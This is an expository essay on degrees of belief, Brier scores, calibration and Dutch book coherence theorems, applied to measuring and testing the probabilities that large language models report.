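# Bets and proper scoring rules as measures of an AI model's degrees of belief

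## Degrees of belief and the numbers a model reports

People hold some beliefs more firmly than others. A meteorologist may be certain that tomorrow is Friday, fairly confident that it will rain and doubtful that it will snow. Philosophers and statisticians represent the strength of such a belief with a number from 0 to 1, called a credence. A credence of 1 means certainty that a claim is true, and 0 means certainty that it is false. Credences can't be measured directly, so they have to be elicited, which means using a procedure that gets the agent to reveal them. One classical procedure is to ask at what price the agent would bet on the claim. The other is to ask for a probability and penalise the answer by a formula once the truth is known. Researchers now use both on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which will give a percentage for almost any claim on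 request.

Philosophers disagree about what a credence, or numerical degree of belief, measures. *Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran 2015), a paper on how plain belief relates to degrees of belief, lists the main positions. On the betting view, having credence 0.4 in rain just is being willing to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains at any price below 0.4, and to sell one at any price above 0.4. Some philosophers hold weaker versions, on which a credence is a commitment to regard the bet as fair, or a summary that makes the best sense of all the agent's decisions. Others hold that a credence helps to guide action but is a different kind of thing from a readiness to act. The dispute matters for an AI model that has never placed a bet, though the mathematics is the same on every view.

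### Events, atoms and the axioms

Suppose we classify tomorrow's weather in one town as dry, rain or snow, counting any day with some snow as snow. Exactly one of these outcomes will occur, and we don't divide them further, so they are the atoms of this example. An event is a set of atoms. For example, "precipitation" contains rain and snow, and "no snow" contains dry and rain. Three atoms make eight events, including the set of all three atoms, which must occur, and the empty set, which cannot.

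Probabilities of events obey three axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives in roughly this form:

- No event has a probability below 0.
- An event that must occur has probability 1.
- If two events cannot both occur, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

If there are finitely many atoms, a probability function assigns each atom a non-negative number, and these numbers add up to 1. The probability of any event is the sum of the numbers assigned to its atoms. If dry has probability 0.6, rain 0.3 and snow 0.1, then precipitation must have probability 0.4 and "no snow" must have 0.9.

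A set of credences or reported probabilities is coherent if at least one such distribution over the atoms agrees with it. The set need not cover every event. Someone who gives only a probability of 0.4 for precipitation is coherent, and many distributions fit. If they add 0.1 for snow, exactly one distribution fits. If they instead add 0.5 for snow, none fits, because every snowy day is a day with precipitation. Incoherence is often harder to spot. Probabilities of 0.3 for rain, 0.1 for snow and 0.5 for precipitation each look sensible on their own, but those for rain and snow add up to 0.4, not 0.5.

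The axioms also allow high credence in each of many claims alongside high credence that at least one of them is false. Easwaran's title character has written a carefully researched book and believes every claim in it, but she also believes it contains a mistake, because she knows that every earlier book on the subject did. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but the corresponding credences can satisfy the axioms. If she has a credence of 0.99 in each of 100 claims, she can also have a credence of 0.99 that at least one is false, because the 100 separate chances of error, at 0.01 each, can add up to as much as 1.

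The words "must occur" in the second axiom are hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three readings, which require certainty about the truths of propositional logic, all logical truths, or all necessary truths. On the widest reading, an agent with any doubt about a mathematical theorem is incoherent, however reasonable the doubt. Easwaran instead builds the atoms (he calls them situations) out of the agent's own uncertainties, so an agent who does not know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus may have an atom in which they are different objects. Anyone who tests a language model for coherence also has to choose the atoms, and that choice determines which logical connections the model's numbers must conform to.

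### Coherent, accurate, calibrated

Coherence concerns only how an agent's numbers fit together. Suppose a forecaster assigns probability 1 to snow, 0 to rain and 0 to dry weather. These numbers form a valid probability distribution, so the forecaster is coherent, but if the next day is dry, the forecast is as wrong as it could be.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a measure of how wrong forecasts are, now called the Brier score. Each day's score is the sum, over all categories, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the category occurred, 0 if not). These daily scores are then averaged. A perfect forecast scores 0. The worst possible score is 2, which a forecaster gets for being certain of snow when it doesn't snow.

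Calibration is a different property, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, 70% are true. A forecaster can achieve this without learning anything about any particular day. In Brier's worked example, a forecaster gave ten probabilities of rain, and rain fell on three of the ten occasions. Someone who had answered 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but their penalty would have been 0.98 on each wet occasion and 0.18 on each dry one. That averages 0.42, against 0.19 for the real forecasts. The constant answer would probably do worse in practice, because nobody knows the frequency beforehand; a guess of 0.2 from climate records would have scored 0.44. Brier warned that a good match between forecasts and frequencies is not enough to show that the forecasts are useful. One also has to know how often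 the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1, where the most useful forecasts lie.

The same trick works for a language model. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) consider a rule that reports the model's overall hit rate as its confidence in every answer. They measure calibration error by sorting answers into twenty bins by confidence and taking the root mean square of the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by bin size. The rule puts every answer in one bin, where the gap is zero because the reported confidence equals the hit rate. It therefore gets a perfect calibration score, even though it assigns the same confidence to questions the model has mastered and questions on which it is guessing.

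The rule can also easily give incoherent degrees of belief. Suppose the hit rate is 70% and the model gives two incompatible answers when asked the same question twice. Each answer gets 0.7, for a total of 1.4, but the probabilities of incompatible answers can't add up to more than 1.

Matta and colleagues add that calibration is a property of a forecaster on a particular set of questions, and may not hold on part of that set. Their proof uses the subset of questions that the model got wrong. This is a harsh choice, because anyone who gave those wrong answers a probability above zero would look overconfident on it. But calibration can also fail on fairer subsets, such as individual subjects. A model can be calibrated over a whole benchmark because its overconfidence in law offsets its underconfidence in chemistry. Coherence does not depend on outcomes, so one can check it before they are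 known.

### What bets and scores are for

Brier complained that forecasters knew the formulas used to judge their work, and that it was often easier to work out what a formula would favour than to analyse the weather. A forecaster might therefore "hedge" by announcing something other than what he thought would happen. Brier wanted a score that gave nobody a reason to do this. His own score achieves this, at least for a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty, because he minimises that penalty by reporting his actual credence. Statisticians now call a score with this property proper.

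A bet can also give an agent a reason to report its actual credence. For example, an agent with credence 0.4 in precipitation might have to name a single price, its betting quotient, at which it will either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if precipitation comes. If it names 0.5, it may have to buy the bet for more than the 0.4 it thinks the bet is worth. If it names 0.3, it may have to sell the bet for less than that. It avoids both risks by naming 0.4.

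Bets and scores both give an agent a reason to report its credence, and both also test whether a set of reports is coherent. Take again the example of rain at 0.3, snow at 0.1 and precipitation at 0.5. If these are betting quotients, an opponent can combine bets at those prices so that the agent loses money whatever the weather. Gamblers call such a combination a Dutch book. If the same numbers are scored as forecasts, some other set of numbers has a lower Brier penalty whatever the weather.

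The test requires no actual bets or penalties, and the agent need not care about money or scores, or know that anyone is testing it. The test only does arithmetic on three numbers, and the result is the same wherever they come from. An incentive, by contrast, works only if the agent has a credence to report and its reports respond to the reward. It is unclear whether a language model meets either condition.

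The coherence test also does less than an incentive to report sincerely would, because insincere or invented reports can still be coherent. A forecaster who privately gives snow a probability of 0.1 but reports that it is certain passes the test.

The two uses developed together. Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926) proposed measuring belief through betting and remarked in passing that someone who broke the laws of probability could be offered a set of bets, called a book, that guaranteed a loss. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti identified degrees of belief with betting quotients and defined them as "coherent" if no such book could be made against them. Brier's score (1950) arose separately, from the practical need to grade forecasters. Leonard Savage's "Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations" (1971) gave a general theory of scores under which honest reporting earns the best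 expected score. De Finetti's *Theory of Probability* (1974) added penalties to bets as a second way both to measure credences and to define coherence.

### Three ways to get a number from a language model

All of this presupposes numbers to bet on or to score. The probabilities a language model produces are about text. Given some words, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) comes next. It writes by drawing a token from that distribution, appending it to the text and repeating the process. The probability that "David" follows "Who directed Fight Club?" is not yet a credence about who directed the film.

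Researchers use three techniques to get from text to claims about the world. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates them with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

The simplest method is to ask the model. A researcher prompts it with a question such as how confident it is that Fincher directed the film, and records 0.75 if the output is "75%". Matta and colleagues first have the model answer a factual question, then prompt it for the probability that its answer is correct. The researcher needs no access to the model's inner workings, but must assume that the model can detect its own uncertainty and express it as a suitable number. Because the model samples its words at random, the same question may also produce 75% one time and 90% the next.

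A second technique skips the words and reads the token probabilities. The prompt presents the claim and asks whether it is true or false, and the researcher looks at how much probability the model gives to the token "True" as its next output. Some of the total usually goes to other tokens, so the usual formula rescales:

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If "True" has a probability of 0.60, "False" has 0.20 and all other answers share the rest, the result is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Computing it takes a single pass through the model and no random sampling. The formula makes the results for "True" and "False" sum to 1 within one prompt. But the results for "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "Fincher did not direct *Fight Club*" need not sum to 1 when the researcher presents them in separate prompts, so checking whether they do is a test of coherence.

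In the last technique, the researcher asks the model many times who directed the film, without mentioning confidence, and counts the answers. If 95 of 100 answers are "David Fincher", the estimate for Fincher is 0.95. If 40 are Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, the estimate for Fincher is 0.40. The estimate for any answer is the number of samples that agree with it divided by the total number of samples. Someone must first decide which wordings count as the same answer, and Matta and colleagues use another language model call to do this. Because shares of a total always add up to 1, the estimates for rival answers to one question always pass the most obvious test of coherence, whatever is going on in the model.

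Counting samples measures a credence only if the model's answers vary in proportion to its uncertainty. Matta and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and observe that most of the literature on sampling relies on it implicitly. The assumption is strong because, as they note, a rational agent marked simply right or wrong gives the answer it considers most likely. If such an agent had credence 0.40 in Fincher and less in anyone else, it would answer "Fincher" every time, and the count would put its credence at 1. The share of samples that give each answer also depends on the temperature, a setting the researcher chooses that controls how random the model's draws are.

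Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences for these techniques to measure, but they find the evidence inconclusive. The techniques certainly disagree with one another. Matta and colleagues ran all three on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, using 1,500 short factual questions and sixteen samples for each. Stated confidence and the "True" token both gave values clustered near the extremes, with calibration errors of 0.78 and 0.70, against 0.25 for the sample shares. The stated confidences for the different answers to one question should have summed to 1, but the sum differed from 1 by about 5 on average, an error as large as if the model had reported near-certainty in each of six incompatible answers.

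The order reversed on another test, which used two-step questions such as "In what year was the director of *Fight Club* born?" Supplying the director's name in the prompt makes the question easier, so the model's confidence should not fall. Confidence measured by sample shares fell on 31% of such questions, compared with only 4.9% for stated confidence. The lower figure doesn't show that stated confidence is the better measure, because it stays near 1 and so has little room to fall.

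Matta and colleagues interpret the 31% as incoherence in the model itself. Some of it must be noise, since a share based on sixteen samples has a standard error of up to 0.125. They also argue that a failed coherence test shows either that the model's credences are incoherent or that the technique measures them wrongly, and that one may attribute the failure to the credences only if the technique gives steady results under rewording. Sample shares shifted by 0.16 on average when the researchers put the same fact to the model in two phrasings, so their own framework gives a reason for caution about their interpretation.

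## Betting quotients, sure loss and sure gain

Matta and colleagues' coherence tests each checked one relation between a model's numbers, such as whether the numbers for rival answers add up to 1. Betting gives a test that covers every relation at once, and a measure of how badly a set of numbers fails it. Philosophers have also used betting to argue that an agent whose numbers fail the test is irrational, but that argument is much less secure than the mathematics behind the test.

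### A bet with two sides

An agent with a betting quotient of 0.3 for rain will pay 0.3 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains. It gains 0.7 if it rains and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. It will also sell the bet for 0.3, in which case it loses 0.7 if it rains and gains 0.3 if it doesn't. The single price is an idealisation, since a cautious agent would pay less to buy the bet than it would charge to sell it.

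The amount that a bet pays if the event occurs is its stake. The price grows in proportion, so a bet on rain with a stake of 10 costs this agent 3. In general, the buyer's net payoff is

stake × (outcome − quotient)

where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. With a stake of 10, the agent gains 7 or loses 3. A negative stake makes the agent the seller: with a stake of −10 it loses 7 if it rains and gains 3 if it doesn't.

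Suppose an agent has a quotient of 0.6 for some event A and 0.7 for not-A. An opponent sells it both bets, each with a stake of 1. The agent pays 1.3 in total, and exactly one of the bets will pay 1.

| | A occurs | A does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the bet on A for 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Buys the bet on not-A for 0.7 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Total | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The agent loses 0.3 in every atom, so the two bets are a Dutch book. With the same quotients and ten times the stakes, it would lose 3, so the raw loss is a poor measure of how incoherent the agent is. Dividing the loss by the total stake removes the effect of stake size. Here the total stake is 2, so the loss is 0.15 per unit staked.

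The opponent doesn't have to know anything about A, because the agent in a Dutch book loses whether A is true or false. Someone who already knows whether A is true can win money from almost anyone, but only because of how A turned out. Alan Hájek points out in his survey *Dutch Book Arguments* that the opponent need not be clever or hostile either, since a fool or a well-wisher could offer the same bets by accident.

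### De Finetti's theorem

The central result goes back to de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*. For finitely many events, two conditions are equivalent:

- No set of bets at the agent's betting quotients loses the agent money in every atom.
- At least one probability distribution over the atoms agrees with all the quotients.

An agent is therefore open to a Dutch book exactly when its quotients are incoherent. Philosophers often split this into two theorems. The Dutch book theorem is that incoherent quotients allow a sure loss, and the converse theorem is that coherent ones do not. Hájek credits the converse to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955. He thinks Ramsey was well aware of it in 1926, although no proof by Ramsey survives.

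The converse is easier to prove. Suppose some probability distribution agrees with all the quotients. Under that distribution, the expected payoff of a bet is its stake times the difference between the event's probability and the betting quotient, which is zero. Any combination of these bets therefore has an expected payoff of zero. If the agent lost money in every atom, the expected payoff would be an average of negative numbers, which cannot be zero. So the agent doesn't lose in at least one atom.

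The usual proof that quotients violating the probability axioms allow a sure loss takes the axioms one at a time. An agent with a negative quotient for an event would pay someone to accept a bet on it, and would lose a further 1 if the event occurred. An agent with a quotient of 0.9 for an event that must occur would sell the bet for 0.9 and pay out 1. For the addition axiom, suppose the agent's quotients are 0.3 for rain, 0.1 for snow and 0.5 for precipitation. The agent buys the bet on precipitation for 0.5 and sells the bets on rain and snow for a total of 0.4. The payouts cancel whatever the weather, so the agent loses 0.1. If its quotient for precipitation were below 0.4, the opponent would reverse all three bets.

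These recipes work only if the agent has a quotient for each event that the axiom mentions. An agent with quotients of 0.5 for snow and 0.4 for precipitation is incoherent, but if it has no quotient for rain, we can't check whether its quotients add up correctly. A general proof has to cover agents with missing quotients, as a geometric proof does.

The agent's quotients, 0.5 for snow and 0.4 for precipitation, form the point (0.5, 0.4). Each atom is also a point, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't: dry is (0, 0), rain is (0, 1) and snow is (1, 1). A probability distribution over the atoms gives a weighted average of these points, so the coherent pairs of quotients fill the triangle with these corners. The agent's point lies just outside the triangle, and the nearest point in it is (0.45, 0.45).

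The opponent now sets its own stake on each event equal to the coherent number minus the agent's number, which gives −0.05 on snow and +0.05 on precipitation. It therefore sells the agent a small bet on snow and buys a small bet on precipitation from the agent. The opponent gains 0.005 if the day is dry, 0.055 if it rains and 0.005 if it snows. The agent loses these amounts, so it loses in every atom.

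The same choice of stakes works for any incoherent set of quotients. Call the agent's point p, the nearest coherent point c and the list of stakes b = c − p. Let m be the point for any atom, and let a dot between two lists mean that we multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. If we move a small fraction t of the way from c towards m, we stay in the coherent set, and the squared distance from p becomes

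|b|² + 2t b·(m − c) + t²|m − c|²

If b·(m − c) were negative, this would be less than |b|² for a small enough t, and c would not be the nearest coherent point after all. So b·(m − c) is at least zero. The opponent's profit in this atom is

b·(m − p) = b·(m − c) + |b|²

which is at least |b|², and |b|² is positive because p lies outside the coherent set. This holds for every atom, which completes the proof. In the weather example |b|² is 0.005, exactly what the opponent gains on dry and snowy days. De Finetti's parallel argument from squared-error penalties leads to the same concept of coherence, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*.

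The Dutch book test is complete because the two conditions are equivalent. If a model's probabilities for a set of events allow no Dutch book, no other check of those numbers against the probability axioms can find a fault. Andrews (2026) stresses this point in *Revealed Rationality*, which proposes using such theorems to evaluate AI models. A researcher who checks only selected relations among the probabilities may miss a fault. Even the complete test covers only the events in the set, though, so asking the model about another event may expose an incoherence.

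### The largest guaranteed profit

A test with only two results treats quotients of 0.6 and 0.7 for A and not-A the same as 0.6 and 0.41. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, grade the failure by the largest profit that an opponent can guarantee per unit of total stake, which they call the arbitrage profit. The opponent chooses a stake for each event, positive to buy and negative to sell. Its profit in the worst atom is

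min over atoms j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

where bᵢ is its stake on event i, pᵢ is the model's stated probability for that event, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if atom j belongs to the event and 0 otherwise. The opponent makes this worst-case profit as large as it can, subject to the limit

Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Without the limit, it could double any guaranteed profit by doubling its stakes. It can always bet nothing, so the arbitrage profit is never below zero.

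Finding the best stakes is a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The quantity maximised is the guaranteed profit, t, and the constraints require the opponent's profit to be at least t in each atom. Splitting each stake into an amount bought and an amount sold removes the absolute values. Andrews notes that a computer can solve such a program in time polynomial in the number of events and atoms. However, the number of atoms can grow quickly, with ten unrelated yes-or-no events producing 1,024.

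If the agent's quotients for A and not-A are 0.6 and 0.7, the opponent sells the agent half a unit of each bet and makes 0.15. This gain equals the distance from the agent's quotients to the nearest coherent pair. Coherent quotients for A and not-A must add up to 1, and the closest such pair is 0.45 and 0.55, each 0.15 below the agent's quotient. In any other coherent pair, at least one quotient is more than 0.15 away from the agent's.

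Andrews and Sarkar prove that the two numbers always match. The arbitrage profit equals the greatest gap on any single event between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent set, where "nearest" means that this greatest gap is as small as possible. The proof has three steps:

1. Fix the opponent's stakes. Its profit in the worst atom equals its lowest expected profit under any probability distribution over the atoms, because an average cannot fall below the smallest of the numbers that go into it. We can therefore imagine that the opponent picks stakes and an adversary then picks the distribution that is worst for it.
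2. The expected profit is linear in the stakes and linear in the distribution, and both come from closed, bounded, convex sets. Under these conditions the minimax theorem, a standard result of game theory, implies that the order of moves makes no difference. So let the adversary pick the distribution first.
3. The opponent now faces a known gap on each event between the distribution's probability and the stated one. Its best move is to put its whole stake on the event with the largest gap, which earns it an expected profit equal to that gap. The adversary therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible.

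The result makes the measure easier to interpret. If a coherent forecaster rounds its probabilities to four decimal places, each one changes by at most 0.00005, so rounding alone can't produce an arbitrage profit above 0.00005.

Andrews and Sarkar work through a case in which a language model gave probabilities for a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. It gave 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The probabilities for the two narrow ranges should add up to the probability for the wide range, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. An opponent who buys a third of a unit on each narrow range and sells a third of a unit on the wide one gains about 0.0111, whatever the stock does. Raising the probabilities for the narrow ranges by 0.0111 each and lowering the one for the wide range by the same amount would make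 all three coherent.

The profit is only a third of the shortfall because three bets share the stake. The same effect makes arbitrage profits hard to compare across sets with different numbers of events. If the stated probabilities of ten categories add up to 1.1 instead of 1, the arbitrage profit is 0.01. With two categories and the same excess, it is 0.05.

### Bets with a condition

So far the agent has had no price for one event given another, such as snow given precipitation. De Finetti introduced a bet for this purpose that is called off if the condition fails. A bet on snow given precipitation pays 1 if it snows and 0 if it rains. If the day is dry, the seller refunds the price.

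The price of this bet must fit with the other prices. Suppose the agent's quotient is 0.5 for snow given precipitation, 0.4 for precipitation and 0.1 for snow. The opponent arranges three bets:

| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys snow given precipitation, stake 1, for 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Agent buys precipitation, stake 0.5, for 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Agent sells snow, stake 1, for 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
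| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The first two bets together have the same payoffs as a single bet on snow at a price of 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4). The agent pays 0.2 for this combination and sells the single bet on snow for 0.1.

The general case works in the same way. Let x be the agent's quotient for A given B, and y its quotient for B. If it buys the conditional bet with a stake of 1 and a bet on B with a stake of x, it pays xy for the second bet. Its net payoff from the pair is:

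- if A and B both occur, (1 − x) + (x − xy) = 1 − xy
- if B occurs without A, −x + (x − xy) = −xy
- if B does not occur, 0 − xy = −xy

These are the payoffs of a bet on "A and B" at a price of xy. If the agent's quotient for "A and B" is anything else, the opponent has it buy the dearer version and sell the cheaper one. The agent therefore avoids a sure loss only if it obeys the product rule:

quotient for (A and B) = quotient for (A given B) × quotient for B

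When the quotient for B is above zero, we can divide by it to get the usual formula for conditional probability. In the weather example, a quotient of 0.25 for snow given precipitation would make the agent coherent. If the quotient for B is zero, both sides of the rule are zero, so the conditional bet can have any price.

The price of a conditional bet is not always a good measure of a conditional credence. In an example Hájek adapts from the philosopher Colin Howson, you think that if the CIA is spying on you, you will probably never know, because the agency is good at hiding its spying. But a bet on your knowing, conditional on the spying, is settled only after someone has established that the CIA is spying on you. By then you would almost certainly know, so the bet is worth a high price to you even though your conditional credence is low.

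The product rule also applies only to prices that the agent has at one time, so it does not determine what the agent should believe after it learns that precipitation has fallen. David Lewis gave a separate Dutch book argument that the agent's new credence in snow should then equal its old credence in snow given precipitation. His argument uses bets made at two different times, and Hájek notes that fewer philosophers accept its conclusion.

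### From a sure loss to irrationality

De Finetti's theorem is about prices. To get from there to a claim about rational belief takes further premises, which Hájek sets out in roughly this form:

- An agent's credences match its betting prices.
- If those prices break the probability axioms, there is a Dutch book at those prices.
- If there is such a Dutch book, an opponent can make the agent lose whatever happens.
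- An agent open to such a loss is irrational.

The conclusion is that an agent whose credences break the axioms is irrational. Hájek adds that the argument relies on the converse theorem, which many presentations leave out. A sure loss is a reason to obey the axioms only if obeying them offers some protection from it.

Credences don't match prices in many ordinary cases. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus may accept terrible odds for a chance of getting it. A claim that nobody can ever check makes a poor bet, however strongly one believes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey noticed that people may not bother with very small stakes, and the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom observed that a seller gets the money at once while a buyer has to wait.

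The usual reply is to keep the stakes moderate, or to count payoffs in utility (how much the agent values an outcome) instead of money. But the standard way to define utility uses another theorem, also due to Ramsey. It shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if it had both a utility for each outcome and credences that obey the probability axioms. Hájek points out that anyone who accepts those rules already has an argument for the axioms and does not need the Dutch book argument.

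A subtler difficulty concerns how an agent gets from a credence to a fair price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it from Brian Hedden, who noticed that the usual argument assumes that an agent's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. Take an agent with credences, not quotients, of 0.6 in A and 0.7 in not-A. Suppose it works out the expected value of buying the bet on A at a price of r by weighting the gain of 1 − r by 0.6 and the loss of r by 0.7. The bet is fair when

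0.6(1 − r) = 0.7r

and so r is about 0.46. The same calculation gives a fair price of about 0.54 for the bet on not-A. The two prices add up to 1, and no opponent can make a Dutch book from them, although the credences are as incoherent as before. A defender can reply that a credence just is a fair price, in which case there is no calculation to go wrong. That reply is open only to someone who accepts the betting view of credence.

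None of this affects the arithmetic. Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. They don't need to assume that the model's credences match its prices unless they want to call the model irrational.

### The same numbers allow a sure gain

The agent with quotients of 0.6 for A and 0.7 for not-A should be as willing to sell the two bets as to buy them, because a betting quotient is a price for either side. If it sells both, it collects 1.3 and pays out 1 whether or not A is true, a sure gain of 0.3. Every Dutch book turns into a sure gain for the agent if the two parties swap sides, and Hájek calls the result a "Czech book".

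The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alan Hájek's mirror image of the Dutch book argument. If your betting quotients break the probability axioms, there are bets at those quotients that make you richer whatever happens, and if your quotients obey the axioms, there are none. Since a sure gain is good, it would follow that you ought to break the axioms. This conclusion is absurd, but the reasoning looks just like that of the Dutch book argument, because if possible losses count against incoherence, possible gains should count in its favour.

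The argument covers only bets that the agent considers exactly fair. Hájek repairs it by also including bets that the agent considers favourable, since an agent that would accept a fair bet should be even happier to accept a favourable one.

A coherent agent can have a sure gain if it accepts bets it considers favourable as well as those it considers fair. Suppose its credences are 0.4 in A and 0.6 in not-A, and someone offers to sell it a bet on each, at 0.3 for A and 0.5 for not-A, where the winning bet pays 1. Each price is below the agent's credence, so it buys both bets for 0.8 and gains 0.2 whether or not A is true. Incoherence therefore gives no special access to sure gains, although it does expose an agent to sure losses that a coherent agent avoids.

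Incoherent agents who accept favorable bets as well as fair ones are still open to a sure loss, because the fair bets alone can produce one. If an agent is coherent, its credences agree with a probability distribution under which each bet it accepts has an expected payoff of zero or more. Any combination of these bets then also has an expected payoff of zero or more, so it can't lose in every atom, since that would make its expected payoff negative.

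The repair defeats the mirror-image argument, but it doesn't show that an incoherent agent will do badly. If everyone it meets offers it the generous side of each bet, it will make money. One response is to assume an opponent who wants to win. Hájek describes a zero-sum game, based on a proposal by de Finetti, in which the agent posts its numbers, an opponent chooses the stakes, and the agent is credited with its most favourable outcome. The opponent will never choose bets that give the agent a sure gain, because it can always set the stakes to zero. The agent can therefore do no better than break even, and only coherent numbers guarantee that it will. This makes incoherence a mistake in the game, but few people face such an opponent outside it.

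### Are bets that are fair singly fair together?

Most Dutch books contain several bets. The Dutch book argument assumes that if an agent would pay 0.6 for one bet and 0.7 for another, it should pay 1.3 for both. This assumption is usually called the package principle, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a post on a blog about mathematical philosophy, lists it as a separate part of the argument's first premise. The argument for the addition axiom needs the principle, but it isn't needed when a single bet causes the loss, as when an agent sells a certain payment of 1 for 0.9.

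People often value packages differently from their parts. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of a traveller with 2 dollars. The bus home costs 1 dollar, but he would rather take a taxi for 6. He would risk 1 dollar to win 6 on a die landing six, and he would accept the same bet on a five. But he would refuse both bets together, because if he lost both he would have to walk.

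This is not confused, and an agent could similarly value a bet on A at 0.6 and a bet on not-A at 0.7 when each is taken separately, but value the pair at 1. It would then decline if the opponent offered it the pair for 1.3.

Armendt replies that the problem in the traveller's case arises because the bets are in dollars. Losing the bus fare deprives him of more than a dollar's worth of value, so the stakes should be in units of value instead. Someone might still object that two losses together are worse than the sum of the two. But then doubling the loss on a single bet should also make it more than twice as bad. A person who thinks this has no single betting quotient for all sizes of stake, and should already have rejected the assumption that a credence corresponds to one. Armendt thinks that the most natural reasons to doubt the package principle are all reasons to reject the betting model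 of belief altogether, and don't expose a separate gap in the argument.

His reply covers many cases, but only those in which a package is worth less than its parts. A package can also be worth more than its parts. Some people would pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that cover the same risks, and Armendt admits that such cases are possible, though he finds plausible ones harder to construct. Hájek adds cases in which placing one bet changes the chance of winning another. He may be confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes a bet on her good mood less likely to win.

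Restricting the argument to bets that don't interfere with each other doesn't help. An agent might be incoherent only about events whose bets do interfere, and the restricted argument wouldn't show that incoherence.

The principle is even less plausible for infinitely many bets. Hájek takes an example from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Each piece is worth eating on its own, but eating all of them is a disaster. The theorem for finitely many events avoids this problem because its Dutch books contain only finitely many bets.

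### The agent who declines to bet

An incoherent agent can also avoid every Dutch book by refusing to bet, and in real life most people face no cunning opponent. Hájek compares the threat of a Dutch book to the possibility of a painful death in Venice. Only people who go to Venice run that risk, but it is little reason to stay at home unless such a death is at all likely.

Some defenders reply by describing situations in which the agent must post its quotients and accept any bets the opponent makes at those prices. If the opponent is competent and wants to win, posting incoherent quotients is a bad idea. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter began with cases like this in 1976 and tried to extend the conclusion to all agents.

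The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with this approach. Suppose an agent has to post a price for a mathematical claim that it knows to be either provable or refutable, and its evidence is evenly balanced. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable, but a price of 0.5 guarantees that a well-informed opponent can win half the stake. With a price of 0 or 1, the agent would lose nothing if the price turned out to be right. If the agent gambles on an extreme price for this reason, its price differs from its credence. Showing that a price is prudent when betting is forced therefore does not show that the matching credence is reasonable.

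Some gambles are worse than a sure loss. Hájek would rather lose a penny for certain than run a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. A coherent agent can accept such gambles if its credences are foolish enough.

Many defenders of the Dutch book argument no longer read it as a prediction that incoherent agents will lose money. The objection that agents can refuse to bet would defeat that reading.

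### Two prices for one thing

Ramsey argued that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, "his choice would depend on the precise form" in which he received his options, which Ramsey called absurd. He then remarked that a cunning bettor could make a book against such a person. Brian Skyrms and Armendt defend a reading on which the absurdity is the real flaw and the sure loss is only a vivid illustration of it.

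The agent in the earlier example has quotients of 0.3 for rain, 0.1 for snow and 0.5 for precipitation. A bet on precipitation has the same payoffs in every atom as a bet on rain together with a bet on snow, but the agent values the first at 0.5 and the pair at 0.4. An opponent could therefore sell the agent the bet on precipitation for 0.5 and buy the pair from the agent for 0.4. Armendt calls the flaw of valuing the same thing in two ways "divided-mind inconsistency". The agent has this flaw even if it refuses to bet and nobody exploits it. The agent would also have it if the trades went the other way and produced a sure gain, because that gain would come from the same conflicting prices.

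This reading still relies on the package principle, because the agent has priced the bets on rain and snow separately and the complaint is about the pair. It also has trouble with incoherence that involves only one number. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain of it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this person values anything in two ways. Armendt answers that a bet which pays 1 if a logical truth holds is the same as a gift of 1, so the person gives two values to one payment. But they don't know that the two are the same, and Hájek wonders whether they are being inconsistent or merely don't know all of logic. Easwaran's choice of atoms includes one in which the theorem is false, so the incoherence disappears.

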